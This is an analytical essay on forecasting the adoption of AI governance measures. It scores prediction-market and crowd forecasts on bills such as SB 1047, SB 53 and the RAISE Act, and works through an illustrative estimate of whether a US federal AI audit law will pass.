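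In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if a given event happens. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% and sees a price of 60 cents expects to gain 20 cents on each contract they buy. Buying pushes the price up, so the price reflects what traders believe and how much they will stake on it. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money.

### Unaided experts and their confidence

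Green and Armstrong's experts did little better than chance at predicting decisions in eight conflicts. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS, breaks down their accuracy by confidence and experience. The researchers measured confidence by asking the experts how likely they would have been to change their forecasts if they had spent more time on them. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate, and the 35 low-confidence forecasts were 41% accurate. Experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the more experienced.

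The study is only weak evidence that confidence is a bad sign. The 13-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, and the experts may have felt surest about the conflicts with the most surprising outcomes. Still, the study gives no reason to prefer a confident expert to a hesitant one. Someone choosing between two specialists in AI policy would do better to ask for their past forecasts.

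### Aggregation and distant deadlines

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested political forecasters on a much larger scale. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple extrapolations from past trends were more accurate than the experts. He then led the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a four-year forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that the project's combined forecasts beat those of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

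The project achieved that lead by combining averaging with other methods: it trained people, put them in teams, gave the best forecasters more weight and extremised the results. Simply averaging 30 replies to an AI policy survey would probably bring a smaller improvement. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) says that crowds have repeatedly beaten single experts, but single experts are fairly easy to beat.

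Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead, and a question asked in 2026 about an AI treaty by 2030 falls in that range. The decline may depend on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of up to 25 years and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Nuclear proliferation is slow and visible to people who study it. A binding AI treaty might be similar if it takes years to negotiate, but an emergency agreement would not be.

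One way around the problem is to forecast nearer events. CSET's *Future Indices* describes scenarios about five years away, breaks each into near-term predictors and finds ways to measure them that a crowd can forecast. For an international inspectorate, the predictors might include whether the United States and China define a reportable incident, and whether either country lets foreign experts into a data centre. A crowd can build a track record on such questions within months. Somebody still has to judge how much each predictor raises the chance of an inspectorate, and the track record on short-term questions doesn't test that judgement.

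### Bills close to a signature

The California bill SB 1047 is the strongest example in favor of crowd forecasts. On 20 September 2024, with the bill on Governor Newsom's desk, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77% and the chance of the bill becoming law at 23% (17% with his signature and 6% without it). Newsom vetoed it nine days later.

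A forecaster who relied on the usual veto rate of about 15% would have given the bill an 85% chance of avoiding a veto and scored 0.72, much worse than the Manifold traders' 0.05. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum post written before the decision, asked why the chance of a veto should be so much higher than this base rate. The discussion turned to Newsom's national ambitions and his ties to the technology industry.

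The other platforms are harder to score. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had 118 forecasters, but it shows only their final probability, 1%, and a crowd score of 19.9. Metaculus calculates this score as 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*), where *q* is the probability assigned to what happened, and averages it over the life of the question. A constant forecast of 43% would have got the same score and a Brier score of about 0.18, so the crowd was close to undecided for much of the time. Polymarket, the market with the most money, had 519 traders and a volume of $554,000, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?*, but the trades listed there are at closing prices, so they can't be used to test the market's accuracy.

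A year later, Manifold's traders were much less well informed about SB 53. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% in January 2025 and was still at 52% on 13 September, when the legislative session had ended and SB 53 was ready for the governor. This time the base rate would have given a better forecast. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom had vetoed about 18% of the bills passed in the final days of the previous session, which would have suggested an 82% chance of signing and a score of 0.03.

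New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025). Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of Tetlock's project, put the bill's chances at 58.8%, up from 31% a day earlier, apparently within a week or so of the question opening on 28 November (*Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)*, 2025). Two Manifold markets stood at 80% on 8 December, according to the forum post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*. A week later, both had fallen below 50%.

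| Question | Forecast | Date | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold, 23% | 20 September 2024 | No | 0.05 |
| SB 53 signed by end of September | Dean Ball, 75% | Early September 2025 | Yes | 0.06 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold, 52% | 13 September 2025 | Yes | 0.23 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by 7 February 2026 | Good Judgment Open, 58.8% | About 1 December 2025 | Yes | 0.17 |
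| RAISE Act becomes law, both Manifold markets | 80% | 8 December 2025 | Yes | 0.04 |
| RAISE Act becomes law, second market | Manifold, 49% | 15 December 2025 | Yes | 0.26 |
| RAISE Act becomes law, first market | Manifold, 43% | 16 December 2025 | Yes | 0.32 |

The last Manifold prices before the three decisions, using the first RAISE market, give an average score of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Replacing the 16 December price with the one from 8 December lowers the average to 0.11. With only three bills, a price change over eight days can turn a good record into a mediocre one.

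California could supply a much larger sample, because its governor decides on nearly 1,000 end-of-session bills in about a month. If the veto rate stays at 18%, a forecaster who gives every bill an 82% chance of being signed will get a Brier score of about 0.15, so a crowd would have to do clearly better. The veto rate may well change when Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027. Most of the bills are less contentious than an AI law, so forecasters should also report their scores on the controversial ones separately.

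### Questions about laws and bodies further away

There is less evidence on forecasts made longer before a decision, or before anyone had drafted the institution. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, the crowd put the chance of a federal law regulating AI before 2026 at about 4% in May 2025 and 1% at the end, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. In October 2024, the forecast for 2025 in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* was 1%. An example for a new body is Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, a market on whether the EU would announce an agency to oversee the AI Act before 2025.

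| Question | Forecast | Date | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold, 51% | 31 January 2025 | Yes | 0.24 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by 2026 | Manifold, 63% | 2 August 2025 | Yes | 0.14 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, about 4% | 1 May 2025 | No | 0.002 |
| US–China AI treaty before 2025 | Metaculus, 1% | October 2024 | No | 0.0001 |
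| New EU agency for the AI Act before 2025 | Manifold, 32% | 21 September 2024 | Yes | 0.46 |

Forecasters needed little skill to get very low scores on the federal law and the treaty, because Congress and rival powers rarely take major action within a few months. A useful test of skill needs some questions that resolve Yes.

The EU question resolved Yes and the traders did badly, but there were only five of them, and they may have understood the question better than whoever resolved it. The EU's AI Office was already operating in September 2024, but it is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. If the Office counted, the answer was already Yes when the price was 32%.

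In *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), Good Judgment Open asked a narrower question about timing, whether the EU would publish the Act by 25 May 2024. The crowd's final forecast was 16%. The EU did not publish the Act by then, so the crowd scored 0.03. On Metaculus, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked for a date in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* The last community estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. Both are final forecasts, made when the timetable was nearly settled, so the Metaculus crowd's estimate from 2022 would be more useful to know.

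None of the forecasts in the table was made more than a year before its deadline, so they can't show how accurate crowds are on questions about 2030, such as whether the United States and China will be party to a treaty. The Metaculus forecast on that question fell from 20% to 16% between October 2024 and October 2025. A forecast that changes slowly may be well calibrated, or the forecasters may just have had no news.

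Some of the most relevant decisions are missing because no dated price is available from before they were made. The main one is Congress's 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) resolved No. One trader had argued that the bar would have to get around the Byrd rule, which limits what the Senate can put in a budget bill. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) was at 3%, but that figure seems to date from after the Senate had removed the bar from the bill, so it is not a useful forecast. Traders are still betting on a later attempt. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* was at 38% in November 2025 and 24% in March 2026.

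There is no dated forecast to score for the EU's delay to its duties for high-risk AI systems. The forum post about the RAISE Act reports finding no market on Kalshi or Polymarket. A Polymarket contract on a US AI safety bill in 2025 resolved to No, but Orrery, a site that tracks such contracts, has no price history for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range forecasting, also has no resolved forecast of an AI institution. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters, the name Tetlock gave to his most accurate volunteers, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. People who expect slow progress in AI will probably also expect slow progress in governing it, so errors like this one could carry over into forecasts of AI institutions.

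### Thin markets and disputed wording

A market with few traders can show a precise price that contains very little information. Manifold uses an automated market maker, software that always offers to trade. A simple version might start with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, keep the product of the two numbers constant, and set the probability from their ratio. A bet of 50 on Yes would move the price from 50% to 69%. If the market maker started with 1,000 shares of each, the same bet would move the price only to 52%.

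A market can show a price even when nobody has traded in it. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed 25% with no traders. In the second RAISE market, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025), a trader who had moved the price admitted they had no news. They were marking down inactive markets because the year was about to end, and they invited anyone who knew better to correct the price, as someone soon would in a busy market.

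Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed two almost identical questions about a US–China treaty. One asked whether both countries would be party to it, and stood at 16% for 2030. The other, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asked whether both would sign it, and stood at 26%. Signing is easier than becoming a party, so the second figure should be higher. But the gap can be ignored because only two people had answered the second question, compared with 140 for the first.

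Copied questions cause another kind of confusion. The SB 1047 page on Manifold also listed Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047* at 23%. The price came from 28 Manifold traders betting on a copied question, but someone compiling a track record could easily credit it to Metaculus because of the label. The copied question required the governor's signature, which was trading at 17% on the main market at the time. Since the two prices for the same event were six points apart, comparing forecasts to the nearest percentage point has little value.

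Wording caused the most trouble over the RAISE Act. Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* counted a weakened bill as the same bill, but not a "fundamentally different" one. On 11 December, with lobbyists pushing for California's text, the market's creator announced that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count. The act that Hochul signed had changed so much that he wasn't sure how to resolve the market. He sold his own position and asked Claude and ChatGPT to compare the original and final texts. Both answered that it was the same bill, so he resolved the market as "Has become law". If he had ruled the other way, the 80% forecast of 8 December would have scored 0.64 instead of 0.04.

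The dispute probably doesn't explain why the price fell in mid-December. Under the creator's rule, a copy of SB 53 would have resolved the market as "Not approved by the legislature", and traders gave that outcome only a 0.9% chance. They had given a 57% chance to the legislature's bill failing to become law, which suggests they thought a veto was likely. The price also fell in the second market, which had no such rule.

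AI proposals often become weaker on the way to adoption, so this problem will recur. It is better to ask separately whether a law with a given name will pass and whether it will contain a particular provision, such as outside audits. Combining several events in one prediction also delays the answer. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that the White House would issue an executive order against state AI laws and that the courts would then have the final word. The order came within two months, but the report still had to list its prediction as pending.

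### Forecasts conditional on a crisis

Many people expect governments to create strong institutions to govern AI only after a disaster. A forecaster can express this as a conditional probability, such as the chance of a treaty if a disaster happens. Platforms score such a forecast only if the condition is met, and otherwise annul it.

In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, eleven forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did not. The condition was met and there was no treaty, so the 1% forecast scored 0.0001 and Metaculus annulled the other. The forecasters implied that action against TikTok would make a treaty less likely, but this remains untested because nobody can observe what would have happened without that action.

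Disasters are rarer, and if one has a 5% chance of happening before the deadline, the platform will annul a forecast conditional on it 19 times out of 20. Few people will put much effort or money into a question that probably won't count, and those who do will rarely find out how accurate their forecasts are.

Forecasts also depend on how a crisis is defined. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, held a workshop to forecast AI policies. On average, five or six people answered each question. The workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 might meet that definition, but it led to nothing stronger than a voluntary accord and an incident channel. A definition that required many deaths would exclude the attack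 and should produce a much higher probability of a treaty after a crisis.

One group at the workshop imagined how a crisis might lead to a pause in AI development. In its scenario, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians, public alarm leads the United States to propose a treaty banning very large training runs, and China complies to keep its access to chips. Each added step makes the scenario less likely, even though the detail makes it easier to believe. If each of four steps had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%.

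Conditional forecasts are easier to test when the trigger is an ordinary political event. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, predicted that if Newsom signed SB 53, it would be politically easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act. Both governors signed. The firm gave no probability, and Hochul might have signed anyway, but forecasters could collect many such pairs of bills, since states often copy one another's legislation. Two months after Newsom signed, Good Judgment Open's crowd gave the RAISE Act a 31% chance, so its first forecasters evidently gave his example little weight.

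### Automated forecasters

An automated forecaster is usually a language model that searches the news and estimates a probability from what it finds. These systems have improved quickly. In summer 2025, an entry from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to human forecasters. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, a continuing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In 2026, an AI won one of the seasonal cups.

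A cup covers a few dozen questions on many subjects, nearly all of which resolve within months. The winner among hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as good, though luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise from eighth place to first. The result is a good reason to consult an automated forecaster about next month's vote on a bill. It is much weaker evidence of how well it would forecast a treaty in 2030, because neither the cup nor ForecastBench ranks forecasters separately on laws, treaties or new agencies. Many of ForecastBench's questions also come from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics. A model can extrapolate from a long series of such data, but no comparable series exists for AI inspectorates.

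A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objects more generally that nobody, however intelligent, can predict a chaotic system far ahead without perfect information about its starting point. If adoption depends on an accident that hasn't happened yet, a better forecaster may be only slightly more accurate than a good one. But some of what decides adoption already exists, such as draft texts, vetoes and lobbying records, and a model can read far more of it than a person can.

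Recent models' training data may include the outcomes of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so California's next late-session bills would be a better test of the models' forecasting. Researchers could, at little cost, have several models forecast all of those bills before the governor acts. They could then compare the models' scores with the score of a forecast based only on the veto rate and, for the AI bills, with a human crowd's score.

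## Combining the methods and using the result

None of these methods is accurate enough to rely on alone, so a forecaster will usually apply several to the same question. The example question in this section is whether a federal law in force by 31 December 2029 will require independent audits of frontier AI developers in the United States.

### The state of the question

The question was still open in early December 2026. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and on the day of the White House accord Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His party was due to lose control of the House in January 2027.

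The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees. It will lapse when this Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes two levels of outside checking in the July bill. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual independent audit of their compliance. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate. Breaking either rule could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

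The forecaster then has to decide what counts as adoption. Here, by the deadline, at least one developer must be legally required to have an outside body audit it. The developer may pay the auditor. Executive orders and testing by government staff don't count. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, so a law signed in the second half of 2029 could easily come too late.

The deadline also falls almost a year into the next president's term, so a forecaster who considered only Donald Trump would miss the part of the probability that comes from his successor.

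### Base rate, vetoes and outside options

All the probabilities and similarity ratings in this example are illustrative.

Congress usually enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce. If the figure is 2.5%, that is the starting estimate for any one bill. But more than one bill could create the institution. Anthropic has pitched lawmakers its own draft, which includes independent evaluators whom developers may pay, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Crowell & Moring note that Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a seat in the House, wants independently verified safety standards. If four bills each had an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%.

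The next step is to identify who could block a law. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points to the president's veto. Trump said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. But Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests he may have to reconsider on AI because both parties support action.

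Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, by a count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that left a few races open. If everyone voted, they would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. That would be hard, since even a bipartisan energy-permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, passed with less than two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. The vote was 62 to 33 (65%) in the Senate and 249 to 176 (59%) in the House, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026).

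Trump's outside option is fairly good. He already has the voluntary accord, and in June he signed an order giving the government 30 days to review certain frontier models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but he put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Also in June, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The July bill would limit his ability to act on his own by making its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

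Trump can't easily end state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts so far, none of which is a statute. The July bill offered him part of what he wants, since it would stop states from adding their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, which probably makes the bill easier for Democrats to accept and harder for Trump.

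Democrats can also wait, because the state laws remain if no bill passes, and the next president may be friendlier. Developers have no veto, and some already accept audits in principle. OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September, the first time it had supported such a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

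Suppose there is a 30% chance that Trump would sign a bill with compulsory audits and, if he would, a 50% chance that Congress would send him one. If he would not, there is a 2% chance that Congress would enact one over his veto. The chance of a law by the end of his term is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 16.4%. If there is still no law, the next president has a 10% chance of signing one in time, which adds 8.4 points and brings the total to about 25%.

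### Analogies and expert opinion

The forecaster can then rate recent bills for similarity, as in the structured-analogies procedure.

| Analogy | Similarity out of 10 (illustrative) | Equivalent outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal energy-permitting bill, 2026 | 4 | Audit law |
| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | 3 | Law without audits |
| Utah's HB 286, 2026 | 3 | No law |

The permitting bill gets 4 of the 10 points, so the chance of an audit law based on the analogies is 40%. Counting that bill as a success assumes that Trump will sign it, as he has signalled. He called the bill a "BIG WIN", so treating it as similar to an AI audit law assumes that he could come to want that law too.

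The Utah bill points the other way. A Republican proposed it, and it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Expert opinion is less useful for estimating the probability. On 1 December the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told a panel in Washington that he wasn't confident Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, didn't expect a president to sign one within a year, as Keith reports. Neither gave a probability, and the question extends two years beyond the period they discussed. Their doubts are compatible with all three estimates, so it is better to leave them out of the calculation than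 to invent a figure for them.

A role-play could provide another estimate, with ten groups playing the president's advisers, the leaders of both parties and the developers. But whoever wrote the president's briefing would still have to guess what he wants.

### Pooling the estimates

The three illustrative estimates are 10%, 25% and 40%. Their simple average is 25%.

Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so the three estimates become 1/9, 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying them gives 2/81, and the cube root of that is about 0.2912. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.2912 ÷ 1.2912, or about 22.6%. This method gives more influence to estimates close to 0% or 100% than averaging the probabilities does, which makes sense if a forecaster who says 1% usually has a good reason for not saying 5%.

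Neither method accounts for the fact that all three estimates depend on the same guess about the White House, and this matters much more than the choice between 25% and 22.6%. The veto calculation uses the guess explicitly, and the analogies use it in the similarity ratings. The base rate depends on it too, because an average over all bills fits this one only if the president's attitude to it is typical.

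To see how much Trump's decision matters, the forecaster can make each estimate twice, once assuming that he would refuse a bill with audits and once assuming that he would sign it.

| Estimate (all figures illustrative) | Trump would refuse | 30% chance he would sign | Trump would sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Vetoes and outside options | 12% | 25% | 55% |
| Analogies | 25% | 40% | 75% |
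| Simple average | 14% | 25% | 51% |

The pooled forecast would be 17% if the chance that he would sign were 10%, and 36% if that chance were 60%. Changing this guess therefore moves the forecast by 19 points, while changing the pooling method moves it by about two.

So the forecaster should make one careful estimate of what the White House wants and treat it as a separate input. The Utah letter suggests a refusal, though the White House might object to a state law and accept the same duties in a federal one. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI describes a "remarkable shift" in the AI debate since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, most visible among Trump's officials. Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day" (quoted in McQue (2026), *Regulating AI will being a top priority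 for congressional Democrats*). If Sanders is right, 30% is a reasonable guess for now but may not stay reasonable until 2028.

### When combining helps

Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. J. Scott Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001) reviewed 30 comparisons in which researchers gave every forecast equal weight, and found that combining reduced errors by about 12.5% on average. He recommended using methods and data that differ as much as possible, because the forecasts' errors are then more likely to cancel.

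Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining forecasts. If every pair of forecasts has errors with a correlation of *r*, *n* forecasts are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, three forecasts are worth 1.15 independent ones and a thousand are worth 1.25. With 0.2, three are worth 2.1. A forecaster would therefore gain more from one source with separate information about the president's intentions than from a hundred more people who read the same newspapers.

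The 2016 American presidential election is a well-known example of this kind of failure. Polls underestimated Trump in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania at the same time. The Huffington Post and FiveThirtyEight models were based on much the same polls, but the first gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight's, which made more allowance for polls in similar states being wrong together, gave her about 71%.

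Discussion can also make errors more alike. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions. When participants could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Experts on AI policy often read one another's work, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently.

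Extremising would make the audit forecast worse for the same reason. With *a* = 2, the formula from the previous section would lower the forecast from 25% to 10% by counting one shared doubt three times.

### Deciding what to draft and what to support

A proposal with a low probability may still be worth preparing. William MacAskill's reason for drafting a treaty for his Intelsat-style project is that an opening for one could come suddenly. Suppose, again for illustration, that such an opening has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and that a finished text would then raise the chance of adoption from 20% to 30%. The draft adds one percentage point to the overall chance of adoption, which could easily justify a few months' work if the treaty mattered enough.

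For this purpose, forecasters need to predict which design governments would accept during the opening. Someone with time to draft only one treaty shouldn't simply choose the design governments are most likely to accept today, because a crisis could make them more likely to accept a different one.

The permitting bill shows that openings occur. After the House vote, its sponsor, Senator Shelley Moore Capito, said that she had worked on the reform for years and that many had considered it unachievable in this Congress (RedState's *Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill on Its Way to Trump's Desk* (2026)). Anthropic seems to be preparing similarly, since Congress was out of session when news of its draft appeared in October.

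An advocate choosing what to support needs to know how much a campaign would change the chance of adoption. Suppose the advocate values an audit law at 10 units, and a campaign would raise its chance from 25% to 28%, for an expected gain of 0.3. The advocate might value a ban on superintelligence, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, at 50 units, but a campaign would raise its chance only from 1% to 1.4%, for a gain of 0.2. On these illustrative numbers, the audit law is the better choice, though the ban would be better if the campaign could raise its chance to 1.8%. Nobody can measure differences that small, so this calculation is more useful for ruling out clearly poor options than for choosing between close ones.

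Making a proposal more likely to be adopted can also do harm. The FRONTIER Act developed from a draft that Bullock called the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden so many state laws. An advocate who agreed would want separate forecasts for a bill with and without the clause overriding state laws.

### Using the forecast in scenarios and risk estimates

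AI scenarios contain forecasts of institutions, whether or not their writers treat them as forecasts. *AI 2027* splits into two endings when an oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its developers. The endings therefore depend partly on whether such a body exists and has the power to stop a company.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar assumption in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. He said his estimates allowed for humanity starting to take such risks very seriously, and would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. Someone who is more pessimistic than Ord about governance should therefore raise his figure, and someone who lowers it to account for future regulation would be counting that regulation twice.

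An analyst can make the assumption explicit. Suppose the risk of some AI disaster is 6% with compulsory audits and 10% without them. At a 25% chance of an audit law, the overall risk is 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 10%, or 9%. The risk is 9.4% if Trump would certainly refuse to sign the law, and 8% if he would certainly sign it. In this example, even a large error in the institutional forecast changes the risk by only about a point, so the analyst would do better to spend the time studying how well audits work.

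This calculation assumes that the law is equally likely to pass in safe and dangerous worlds, but governments may be more likely to act if AI systems are visibly getting out of control. Places that adopted audits could then have a higher risk than places that did not, even if the audits helped. An analyst who expects this should estimate the chance of the law separately for each kind of world.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

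A published forecast can alter what it predicts. Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is about to fail. A forecast that a proposed institution won't be adopted can have the same effect, because legislators, donors and companies don't want to waste effort on a proposal they expect to fail.

Suppose an audit law has a 10% chance if nobody expects it to pass, and each additional 10 points in a published forecast attracts enough support to add 4 points. A published forecast of 50% would then raise the chance to only 30%. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes publish a figure that is still right after they react. In this example, that figure is 16.7%, since 10% + 0.4 × 16.7% = 16.7%.

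More than one forecast may be accurate once published. If supporters stay away when the forecast is below 30% and join in when it is above, the true chance of adoption might be 10% in the first case and 40% in the second, so either number would be accurate if published. The expected Brier penalty for an accurate forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.24 at 40%. A forecaster who cares only about their score therefore has a reason to publish the lower number, which discourages supporters.

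A high forecast can also backfire, since it may bring out opponents or persuade supporters that they aren't needed. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that probability forecasts made people more certain about who would win an election, and that participants in an experimental game voted less often when one side had better odds.

Some predictions are negotiating tactics. In its letter about the Utah bill, the White House called the bill "unfixable", although a state House committee had approved it without dissent. The White House was the bill's most powerful opponent, so its statement was closer to a threat than a forecast.

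Advocates have the opposite incentive, because a campaign that looks likely to succeed attracts money and allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Newsweek that voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech" and cited his group's own poll, in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure doesn't measure how many people voted on the issue. The Cato Institute prefers light regulation and predicts that it is the most likely kind to become law. Its argument based on the veto is sound but limited, and readers should check whether a forecaster ever predicts outcomes they oppose.

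The most obvious remedy is to have people with no stake in the result make the forecasts, and to publish their scores. This works slowly for institutions, since nobody can score the audit forecast until 2030, and it doesn't stop an honest forecast from influencing what people do.

Forecasters could also keep their figures sealed until the question resolves, so that the figures don't influence the outcome. But then nobody could use them to decide what to draft or support. A single client could use a private forecast, but that would give the client an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders couldn't check the work.

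Conditional forecasts are a better compromise. A forecast of "14% if Trump would refuse and 51% if he would sign" shows advocates what would have to change, whereas "25%" alone sounds final. Journalists may still quote only the 25%, and at most one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions can be true.

In a decision market, traders bet on what would follow from each option, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the best price. But a trader may profit by making a good option look bad, because the market cancels bets on options that aren't chosen. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that traders have reason to be honest if the decision-maker chooses at random, with at least a small chance of picking each option. A charity might accept a random choice between campaigns, but Congress is unlikely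 to accept one between laws.

Researchers could at least measure how much publishing a forecast changes a bill's chance of passing. They could forecast a few hundred state bills, publish a randomly chosen half of the forecasts and compare how many bills passed in each half. The result would be only a rough guide to the audit law, because publishing a forecast might have no effect on an obscure bill whose sponsors never saw it but a large effect on a famous federal bill.
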